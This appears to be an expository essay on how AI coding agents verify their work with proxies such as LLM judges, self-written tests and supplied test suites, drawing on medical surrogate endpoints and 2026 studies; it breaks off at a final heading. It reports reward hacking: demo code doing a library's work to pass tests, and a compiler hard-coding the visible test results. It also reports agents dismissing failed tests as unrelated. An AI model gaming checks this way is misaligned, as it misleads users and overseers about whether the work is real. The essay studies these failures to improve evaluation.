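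3. Get true evaluations of a small sample of candidates and compare each proxy with them. If the target lies in the future, use old projects with known outcomes.
4. Estimate how often the proxy accepts bad candidates and rejects good ones.
5. Decide how much search the proxy can bear.
6. Keep a second, independent check out of the search and apply it to the result.
7. Tell whoever receives the work which proxy replaced the target.

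Online platforms often need a proxy because they want to know how a change will affect use of the site in six months, but a typical experiment lasts a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 26 experts at a workshop. Participants agreed that it is often hard to find a better proxy than the short-run version of the long-run measure. That version works badly for rare events such as travel bookings, where a platform needs earlier signs of interest. Participants also preferred simple proxies to elaborate statistical models, because people stop trusting a score when nobody can explain why it changed.

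### Agreement among the candidates that matter

Developers often validate a model judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a large set of answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that this can mislead when the judge has to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get worse answers than others, and a judge that detects this has a higher overall correlation, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt.

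Landesberg measures a judge's usefulness by *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{judge}}] - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{best}}] - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{random}}]}.$$

With four answers per prompt, recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Ties caused much of the loss, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs.

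When the judge compared two answers directly, ties dropped from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which inflated recovery, and the gain was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers. Landesberg also took the reference labels as given, so these figures depend on those labels being accurate.

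The right measure of agreement depends on the decision. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 model judges with human graders. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 also passed a test based on Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two graders give the same grade beyond what chance would produce. A judge that marks everything one grade too high can have a perfect correlation and a poor kappa. Inflated grades matter if the agent accepts every answer above a pass mark.

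The check also depends on which candidates get a true evaluation. In the earlier example, 1% of candidates are worthless exploits that outscore everything else, so a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing none. If the agent instead runs 30 trial searches of 100 candidates each and sends only the winners for true evaluation, about 19 of the 30 will be exploits. Both methods use 30 true evaluations, and the second adds only 3,000 proxy scores, which are usually easy to get.

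Trial searches of different sizes also help with the fifth step. If the winners from searches of 20 candidates are better than those from searches of 100, the agent should search about 20. If the winners are still improving at 100, it can search at least that many, though not necessarily many more.

### How much confidence a pass deserves

Suppose a proxy passes 95% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, and a share $p$ of all candidates is correct. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a candidate which passes is correct is

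$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.20\,(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a proxy passes 95% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. If 30% of 1,000 candidates are correct, 285 correct ones and 140 wrong ones pass, so a candidate that passes has a 67% chance of being correct. If only 5% are correct, about 48 correct ones and 190 wrong ones pass, and that chance falls to 20%.

| Share of candidates that are correct | Chance that a passing candidate is correct | Chance that a rejected candidate is correct |
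|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 36% |
| 30% | 67% | 3% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.3% |

The proxy's error rates are the same in every row, but a pass is weaker evidence on a harder task because more of the candidates are wrong. Harder tasks may also produce subtler mistakes, which would raise the false pass rate and make a pass even weaker evidence than the table shows.

Rejections follow the opposite pattern. They are almost always right on hard tasks, but on easy tasks more than a third of the rejected candidates are correct, so an agent that sees a test fail on an easy task should examine the test before changing the code.

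More attempts don't make a pass more trustworthy. If 5% of candidates are correct and the agent makes up to ten independent attempts, it has a 93% chance of getting a pass, but the passing candidate still has only a 20% chance of being correct. Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that revises its work after failing a check is optimising against that check, which can raise the false pass rate.

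On hard tasks, accepting more false fails is usually worthwhile if it reduces false passes. If 5% of candidates are correct, the false pass rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.6% for a pass to give 90% confidence that a candidate is correct. A strict check that rejects half of the correct candidates but passes only 0.5% of the wrong ones would give 84% confidence. Losing that much good work is acceptable if the agent can easily produce more.

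These rates are uncertain because they come from small samples. If 10 of 50 wrong candidates pass, the estimated false pass rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. On the hard task, the probability that a passing candidate is correct could then be anywhere from 13% to 31%. The agent also needs an estimate of $p$, for example from its record on similar tasks.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

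Medical researchers worked on the same problem long before coding agents existed. A trial that waits for deaths or disability takes years and many patients, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known case in which a surrogate failed. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives. The trial randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had been able to suppress, so the drugs had already succeeded by the surrogate measure. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on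 placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had hoped to prevent. The investigators stopped both drugs early.

The correlation between extra heartbeats and death was not enough to justify using the beats as a proxy, because a badly damaged heart can cause both. A drug that removes the extra beats may leave the damage untouched, and may also do harm that a count of heartbeats doesn't measure. The trial did not establish how the drugs killed people. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, require that a treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predict its effect on the outcome. Observing untreated patients cannot establish this, because it is a claim about the effects of intervening. DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, adds that the surrogate must capture all the treatment's effects on the outcome.

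The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a formal criterion in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he required that a valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true endpoint. Leaving out the details of timing, the two main conditions are

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S) \quad\text{and}\quad P(T \mid S) \neq P(T).$$

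The first condition means that once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. The second means that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome. Prentice also required that any effect on the surrogate come with an effect on the true endpoint. The arrhythmia drugs violated the first condition. If the extra beats had captured everything relevant, fewer of the patients on the drugs would have died, but in fact more of them did.

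The criterion applies to agents if $S$ is the proxy score, $T$ is the target value and $Z$ is the way the agent produced the candidate. A given score should then mean the same thing however the candidate was produced. An agent that edits its own tests breaks this condition, because a pass on the edited tests is worth less. Drawing more independent candidates leaves the condition intact but can still do harm. In the exploit example, a candidate that scores 10 is worthless whatever the size of the search. If a proxy is used for selection, the expected target value must therefore also keep rising with the score.

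Prentice's criterion is difficult to verify. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists the conditions researchers usually test: the treatment improves both endpoints, the two are correlated, and the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. The last condition is a weak test because a small trial can easily miss a remaining effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* argues that requiring a surrogate to capture the whole treatment effect is probably unrealistic. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), which deals with online experiments, states that its own version of the assumption is untestable in practice.

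A more practical approach is to check whether the proxy would have led to the right decisions in many past interventions. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) does this with companies' logs of randomised tests. Sigerson and colleagues report that at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

Even a rate like that can hide a class of cases where the proxy fails. Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait, when ranking posts for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The workshop participants thought such reversals were rare overall, but more common for changes to content quality, aggressive monetisation and pricing. They also warned that most platforms have too few long experiments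 to detect a bad proxy. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. An agent's developer who keeps a record of proxy scores and eventual outcomes should sort it by type of task, because a proxy that works for bug fixes may fail for redesigns.

### Stress tests

If true evaluations are scarce, you can also check a proxy by altering candidates in ways whose effect on quality is already known and seeing how the score responds. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a version of this called the Evaluator Stress Test, which uses controlled changes to separate sensitivity to form from sensitivity to content. For example, adding headings and bullet points to an answer changes only its form, so a good judge's score should barely move. Reversing a key step of the argument under the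 same headings should lower the score. If a model's gains disappear once the formatting is removed, the model had learned to raise the judge's score without giving better answers. The method includes an audit of whether each change affected meaning as intended, since a careless rewording can alter the content too.

On 1,200 human-annotated cases from language models, Shihab and colleagues report that 74.2% of the test's alarms were correct (its *precision*) and that it caught 78.6% of the cases of gaming (its *recall*). Precision also depends on how common gaming is, just as the value of a pass depends on how many candidates are correct. If half of the 1,200 cases involved gaming, the test raised a false alarm on about 27% of the honest ones. With the same error rates, just 13% of the alarms would be correct in a setting where only 5% of cases involve gaming.

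Shihab and colleagues report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for the stress test on 2,156 expert-annotated episodes of reinforcement learning in games and simulated robotics. These figures are poor evidence for the test, because the paper's first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), gives identical figures for the same number of episodes but attributes them to six detectors that do not perturb form or content. Two of those detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which an agent that needs a proxy usually cannot measure.

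Developers can test a whole evaluation suite in a similar way, by planting known faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) introduced ten distortions into the behaviour of simulated users and counted how many each suite detected. The paper's own suite detected all ten, and three others detected five or six. The comparison probably favours the new suite, because the same team built it and chose the distortions. All stress tests have this limitation to some extent, because they cover only the weaknesses that somebody thought of, and an optimiser may find others.

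### When the criteria conflict

A good proxy agrees with the target on the candidates the search will reach and ranks the best ones correctly. It also takes little time or money to run, is independent of whoever did the work, and is hard to tamper with. Few proxies have all these qualities, and improving one quality often makes another worse.

A quick proxy allows a larger search, but a larger search needs a more accurate proxy, which tends to be slower. One solution is to use the quick proxy only as a filter. On the hard task above, where a candidate that passed had only a 20% chance of being correct, the proxy would cut 1,000 candidates to about 238 and lose only two or three of the 50 correct ones. A slower, more accurate check could then make the final choice from those 238, with about three quarters fewer candidates to examine.

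An outside reviewer is less likely to repeat the agent's misreading of the task, but may miss details the agent knew. That independence is worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose a candidate on the hard task passes a second check with the same error rates as the first. Confidence in it rises from 20% to 54% if the two checks err independently, but stays at 20% if they err on the same candidates. Two copies of one model with different instructions may be closer to the second case.

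Useful feedback makes an evaluation harder to protect from tampering. An agent that learns exactly which test failed, and why, can fix an honest mistake quickly, but it can also write code that handles only that test. Even a score alone can reveal too much, as it did to the research agents. A developer can keep the evaluation code where the agent cannot edit it, limit the number of submissions, or return only a pass or fail. The last two also slow down honest work, so they best suit the final check.

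### The second check and the disclosure

The second check works only if the search does not use it. If an agent keeps revising its work until it passes the second check, that check has become part of the proxy. Held-out data in experiments has the same problem when it is reused to guide revisions. Even a check that nobody optimises against can become less accurate, as sometimes happens to one monitor when a model is trained against another. It is safest to use the second check once, near the end, and to treat a failure as a reason to distrust the first proxy as well as the candidate.

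Disclosing the use of a stand-in lets the recipient judge how much the substitution matters. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for trials in which software plays the part of a person. Under this rule, researchers repeat the trial with at least two stand-ins that behave differently, holding everything else fixed. They must always name the version of the stand-in, and they must report whether changing it reverses the direction of a result or the ranking of the agents under test. A reversal is a clear sign that the conclusion depends on the stand-in, but agreement doesn't establish that either stand-in behaves like a real person.

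The same practice suits an agent's ordinary reports. Suppose an agent writes, "The site was 30% faster in a replay of last week's traffic, the best of 40 versions I tried, and I have not measured it with live customers." The recipient then knows which proxy the agent used, how many versions it tried and which evaluation is missing, all of which "The site is 30% faster" would leave out.

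## Tests that an agent writes for its own work

A coding agent rarely has an independent check on its work, so it usually relies on tests it writes itself. These tests can catch crashes and slips during the work, but several measurements from 2026 suggest that passing them is very weak evidence that the finished work is correct.

### The test oracle problem

A test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is correct. Software engineers call the second part the *oracle*. Often it is just an expected result, such as 1, 2, 3 when the input to a sorting function is 3, 1, 2. A program can generate millions of inputs, but someone has to know the right answer for each, which is known as the *test oracle problem*.

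An agent that tests its own code usually bases the expected result on its own reading of the requirement. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders "over £50", and the agent takes this to include orders of exactly £50. Its code charges nothing for delivery at £50, and its test checks that the charge is zero. The test passes, and rerunning it would not reveal the misreading.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe a separate problem that can occur even when an agent hasn't misread the requirement. The agent can implement the requirement correctly but test only the cases it thought of, so a later change could break the other cases without making any test fail.

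An agent can make the same error in its code and its tests. If it gives a function the wrong name, its own test will call the function by that name and won't catch the mistake. In *FeatureArc*, the benchmark in which agents build a feature in stages, the hidden tests of the new behaviour failed in 1,304 stages. In 236 of these, the tests did not compile. The agent was responsible in 228 of those cases, mostly because of interface mismatches such as a missing function or a wrong parameter type. Of the missing names, 44.1% were in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% were in an earlier one, so the agents could have looked up most of them.

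### How much a passing self-test predicts

*FeatureArc* has 73 tasks, split into 263 stages, from 53 software projects in four programming languages. The ten agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest models available in autumn 2026. Each agent kept one session and one copy of the code throughout a task, so it built every stage on its own earlier work. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which did best, passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of whole features.

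Wang and colleagues found that 73.8% of stages ended on a passing self-test. Of these stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages that ended on a failing self-test. These figures imply that agents finished on a passing self-test in about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and about 70% of those that failed them.

An agent's self-tests only weakly predict whether its work will pass the hidden tests, and differences in difficulty between stages don't explain this. When Wang and colleagues compared agents working on the same stage of the same task, 52.9% passed the hidden tests after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the overall figures were 68.6% and 68.1%.

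The outcome of the previous stage was much more informative:

| Stages | All stages: passed the hidden tests | Stages ending on a passing self-test: passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a passed stage | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

Success is much rarer after a failed stage, which explains the drop to 24.5%. A pass deserves less confidence when more of the work is wrong. The drop isn't evidence that agents write worse tests after a failure, because a passing self-test adds only one or two points whether or not a stage has failed.

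Success is rarer because the agents build on their own mistakes. Errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of failures in later stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error, and its self-tests rarely rechecked earlier stages. The agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so finding the error seems harder than fixing it.

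Agents also tended to dismiss the failures that their tests did report. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or already present. Agents could have checked whether a failure was already present by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but they did this in only 23 of the 321 cases (7.2%). Many of their explanations may have been right, since nearly half of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests, but at least 155 of the 321 failed them.

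In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that a passing test run was a similarly weak signal on smaller requests. They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects, and started a new conversation for each request. The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Of the submissions that failed, 59% had followed a passing run.

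The first failure in a chain was most often damage to something that already worked. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, which are wrappers that add behaviour to a function. It saw from the project's history that they were new, concluded that no earlier behaviour needed protecting, and redesigned them. But it had added them itself for an earlier request that was no longer in its context, and the redesign made two hidden tests from that request fail. Such damage was uncommon in *FeatureArc*, perhaps because its agents kept the same conversation throughout.

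Even a brief message from outside helped. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents after each failed request only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The agents knew there was a mistake but still had to find it themselves.

### Broader tests and more tests

Self-tests might predict so little because they cover too little of the specification. In *FeatureArc*, 68.4% of stages had checks that exercised every acceptance criterion. Of these, 54.9% passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% of stages where the checks exercised only some criteria. Comparing agents on the same stage gave a similar gap, with pass rates of 50.4% and 38.5%.

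This difference is larger than the one between passing and failing self-tests, but the broader tests may not have caused it. An agent that reads a specification closely enough to test every criterion probably also writes its code more carefully.

Even when the agent tested every criterion, 45% of stages failed. Most of these failures followed an earlier failed stage that the agent hadn't noticed. To see what else went wrong, Wang and colleagues looked at 239 failed stages that didn't immediately follow another failure and ended on a passing self-test covering every criterion. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these, and a missed case or partial implementation for 24.3%. So a test can address the right criterion and still have the wrong expected result.

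The hidden tests were fair, at least in the first expectation that the agents failed, because the agents had the information they needed to meet it. The study's first author examined that expectation in 60 of these stages. A specification stated it outright in 34, it followed from the specifications in 12, and it followed from the existing code in the other 14.

Writing more tests doesn't seem to help much either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examined 3,000 runs in which six models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. The researchers then repeated the tasks with four of the models under revised instructions and compared the resulting 2,000 pairs of runs. According to Bhati's summary in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), instructions to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change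 the outcomes, and agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved.

Bhati also notes that many of these tests worked more like probes than regression tests with clear pass conditions. For example, an agent might print a value to see what the code does. This can help with debugging, but the agent still has to decide whether the value is right, and it bases that judgement on the same reading of the issue that it used to write the code. With 2,000 pairs, the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

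### Suites written from the specification alone

An agent that has written code may shape its tests around that code. To avoid this, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the specification alone. They took one request from each project, collected eight suites per model, and ran the suites on the developers' correct code and on wrong implementations of the same request.

| Model | Suites that did not pass the correct human code | Suites that failed wrong code (95% interval) | Projects behind the second figure |
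|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.1% | 13.0% (1.0–28.9%) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 68.5% (42.5–92.7%) | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 69.9% | 50.8% (23.3–78.3%) | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.8% | 83.5% (67.0–97.5%) | 20 |

For three of the four models, most suites rejected correct code. Between 11% and 24% of the suites could not run, so broken test files may account for part of this. Another likely cause is that the models wrote tests that required details the specification had left open, such as the exact wording of an error message.

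The figures for wrong code are much less certain. Cuadron and Gupta could measure them only on projects where the model had itself produced a wrong implementation, which left 7 to 20 projects per model. The intervals are so wide that they barely support a ranking. A suite that fails almost everything will also catch most wrong code, so the two columns need to be read together. GLM-5.2's suites failed 83.5% of the wrong implementations, but they also failed to pass the correct code 57.8% of the time. Claude Fable 5's suites instead let most wrong code through.

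Hiding the code from whoever writes the tests prevents the tests from copying the code's mistakes. It doesn't solve the oracle problem, because the expected results still depend on one model's reading of the specification.

### Revising code until it passes a generated test

Some systems use generated tests to choose or improve a patch, so they optimise the patch against those tests. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured overfitting on 449 SWE-bench Verified issues. A patch *overfits* if it passes the generated test but fails the project's real tests. One system wrote the patch and another wrote the test from the issue and the old code, both using the same language model.

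Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the generated test, 50 (21.8%) failed the real tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. These models date from February 2025 and May 2024, so the rates may not apply to current agents. Some of the real tests may also have been wrong. Bhati cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve. In 59.4% of those tasks, the tests or the problem description had serious flaws.

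Ahmed and colleagues then took the 220 Claude patches that had failed the generated test and let the model revise the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. Only 22 patches then passed the generated test, and 14 of those failed the real tests. Patches that passed after revision were right only 36% of the time, compared with 78% for those that passed at the first attempt. The revised patches were for issues the model had already struggled with, which probably explains part of the difference. Revision resolved only five more issues overall, because one of the eight correct patches had been correct before revision and the revisions broke two other patches that had been correct.

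In one of these issues, the administration pages of Django, a web framework, displayed stored JSON data in the wrong format. The generated test checked only one simple value, and the revised patch passed it. The patch converted values to JSON and, if the conversion failed, displayed the placeholder for an empty field. But the real test also included a value that JSON cannot represent, which the page should still have displayed as ordinary text. With the patch, the page would have shown the placeholder instead of the user's data.

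Hiding the generated test from the model and telling it only whether its patch had passed did not solve this problem. Fewer Claude patches ended up passing the generated test, 18 instead of 22, but 13 of those 18 still failed the real tests. Giving the agent the project's real tests is different, because their expected results don't come from the agent's own reading of the task.

### Agents that test other people's programs

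Agents can write very effective tests under other conditions. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write tests for 41 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The problems appeared between March and June 2026, after the model's stated training cutoff in January. The agent saw each problem and one correct human solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs meant to expose wrong programs.

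The researchers tested these inputs on 63 wrong programs, written by other models, that had passed the site's public examples. The agent's inputs caught 95.2% of them, compared with 80.9% for the strongest of five other methods. The size of this advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 33.1 percentage points. The 63 programs also include only those that at least one of the compared methods had exposed, so the agent's inputs may miss more than 4.8% of all wrong programs.

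In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues had five agents write tests for 106 older problems from AtCoder, another competition site. Together, the agents' tests caught 906 faulty programs among 20,375 that the site's official tests had accepted. On programs that the official tests had rejected, each agent's tests came within 1.7 percentage points of the official ones.

This success is compatible with the poor record of self-tests because the tasks differ. The auditing agent had not written the programs it was testing, so it wasn't looking for its own mistakes. It could also score well while missing some of the many wrong programs. A self-test has to catch the particular error in the agent's own code, which may be the one the agent is least able to think of.

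Having a separate reviewer write the tests is not enough by itself. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to review finished implementations without saying who had written them, and let them write and run tests. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter, but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. The reviewers' tests failed a wrong implementation and passed its correct counterpart in only 2% to 13% of pairs.

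The three stricter models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. We would expect this if a model reviews code with the same misreading that produced it. The three models also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, so part of the pattern may be a general preference for code that resembles their own.

Sion and April found a clearer benefit from separation. They planted 46 faults in three programs and compared the original agent's tests with those of a verifier that started in a fresh context. The verifier's tests detected more of the faults, although a few had wrong expected results. Using a model from another company brought no further gain. Because the original programs were correct, the study mainly measured how many cases each set of tests covered, and could not show whether a fresh context also removes a misreading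 shared by the program and its tests.

The source of the expected results is probably the most important difference between the Codeforces auditors and the reviewers. Xie and colleagues took expected outputs from accepted human solutions instead of relying on the auditing agent. They ran three solutions to each problem, and used an output only when at least two ran successfully and all the successful ones agreed. Separate programs also checked that every input obeyed the rules of the problem. In the AtCoder experiment, similar checks removed 1,094 accused programs because every input that had exposed them broke those rules, leaving 906. Without the checks, the agents' findings would have been much less reliable.

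Most software projects don't have several independent correct solutions to the same request. An agent can still look for expected results in sources other than its own interpretation of the request, such as a worked example in the specification, behaviour in an older version that the request doesn't change, or an established library that does the same calculation.

### Selection by agreement

If no trusted solution exists, a system can try to infer the right answer from agreement among many attempts. CodeT, an early example from 2022, generates many candidate programs and many tests, then selects one program based on agreement between the programs and tests, as Ahmed and colleagues describe it. A simple version groups the programs that pass the same tests, scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, and selects the group with the highest score.

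Suppose a model writes ten programs to count the days between two dates, including both dates, and eight tests for them. Four of the programs and three of the tests are correct. If the six wrong programs all make different mistakes and the five wrong tests all have different wrong answers, no wrong group is likely to score more than 1. The correct group scores 4 × 3 = 12 and wins, even though most programs and most tests are wrong.

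Now suppose that the wrong programs and tests all leave out the last day. They form a group that scores 6 × 5 = 30 and beats the correct one. Generating more programs and tests would only make this result more certain, because the misreading would recur in the same proportion. Selection by agreement therefore depends less on how often a model is wrong than on whether its errors tend to be the same.

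Xie and colleagues observed this in their audit of the Codeforces answers. They had model-written programs vote on the expected outputs of 1,795 inputs. For 15 of these inputs, more programs agreed on a different answer than on the one from the human solutions. The human answer was right in all 15 cases, and several models had converged on the same wrong answer each time.

Human solutions can also agree on a wrong answer. For the AtCoder problems, Xie and colleagues took their expected outputs from eight accepted solutions, then checked them against a larger sample of accepted programs. This led them to withdraw 125 claims that code was faulty, 123 of them on a single problem. Where they could, they resolved disagreements with a brute-force program, which tries every possibility. Such a program is too slow for large inputs, but it is simple and works differently from the faster solutions,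 so it is less likely to contain the same programming error. It would not help if whoever wrote it had misread the problem in the same way.

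## Tests and numerical checkers supplied to the agent

Some tasks come with a checker the agent can run, such as a project's test suite or a program that scores a mathematical construction. Its expected results don't depend on the agent's reading of the task, so it avoids the main weakness of tests the agent writes itself. It is also usually quick and consistent, so an agent can revise its work hundreds of times without asking anyone. But the agent can break behaviour the checker doesn't test and still pass. Sion and April point out that when work ends as soon as the tests pass, the test suite acts as a reward, and far more programs pass the suite than meet the specification.

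### Building for the tests

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared coding agents with and without access to a test suite. The agents had to rebuild an interactive table for web pages as a reusable library in a different programming framework. The original code served as the specification, so a behaviour was correct if it matched the original. The suite's 222 tests clicked and typed in a demo application, because such a library does nothing visible until an application uses it. The tests could not detect whether the demo's behaviour came from the library.

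Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each did the task three times under three conditions. In the first, they had no access to the tests, and in the second, they could run the tests, which their instructions described as an aid, not the goal. The third condition dropped that warning and some other guidance. Agents with access saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library for four main functions (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation).

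| Condition | Agent | Tests passed, out of 222 | Functions missing from the library or unused by the demo, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
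| Tests without warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents checked their work with unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code and didn't cover what happens when a user drags a column in a browser. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided its unit tests were enough. None of these six runs produced a demo, so the researchers had to connect each library to a small application before scoring it.

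With the test suite available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other, a GPT-5.5 run, never used the suite and scored 161. But in 7 of the 11 high-scoring runs, the demo did some of the library's work itself. Across those runs, the library had working code for 12 functions that the demo never called, and no working code for another 8. Ma and colleagues confirmed that the 12 were unused by disabling the library's code and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

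One of these libraries could therefore give its users less than an unfinished library that scored 165. The unused code may work, but the score isn't evidence that it does. Agents given the test suite also seem to have used it instead of writing their own tests. The three Claude runs without the suite each wrote 10 or 11 test files, and the six with it wrote none.

Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were correct and an agent could pass them by doing the task properly. But putting the behaviour in the demo raises the score without improving the library, so it is reward hacking if the term depends on the method and not on intent. The small applications that the researchers wrote for the first condition suggest a remedy. If the evaluator supplies a demo that gets all its behaviour from the library, an agent can pass only by building the library. Eighteen runs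 of one task can't show how common the problem is or whether the warning helped Claude.

### The gap between visible and held-out tests

A larger experiment covers more kinds of software. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 systems to build, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could run a visible suite that tested each feature separately. A held-out suite then tested the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test would do both in the same query. The researchers measured the gap

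$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, whatever their score on the held-out ones. On tasks with a reference version under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points. On tasks over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, with a program passing every visible test and no held-out test. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The fit is loose ($R^2 = 0.21$), so code size does not predict the gap well on any single task. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but the gaps did not disappear.

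Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that tried in good faith and only partly succeeded would also show a gap. When the researchers read a selection of the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure, which looks like honest proxy error, was a database with separate code for each feature. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

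One of the exploits shows how selection can make the result worse. The agent had to write a C compiler, working inside a search program that kept the version with the highest visible score. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version recognised each visible test program and looked up its result in a 2,900-line table, which the agent had made by running those programs through an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected it. The selection gap was therefore at least 43 points, and stopping the search earlier would have given a more useful result.

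Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked a signal, and don't help much when the work is too hard for it.

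### When honest work cannot pass

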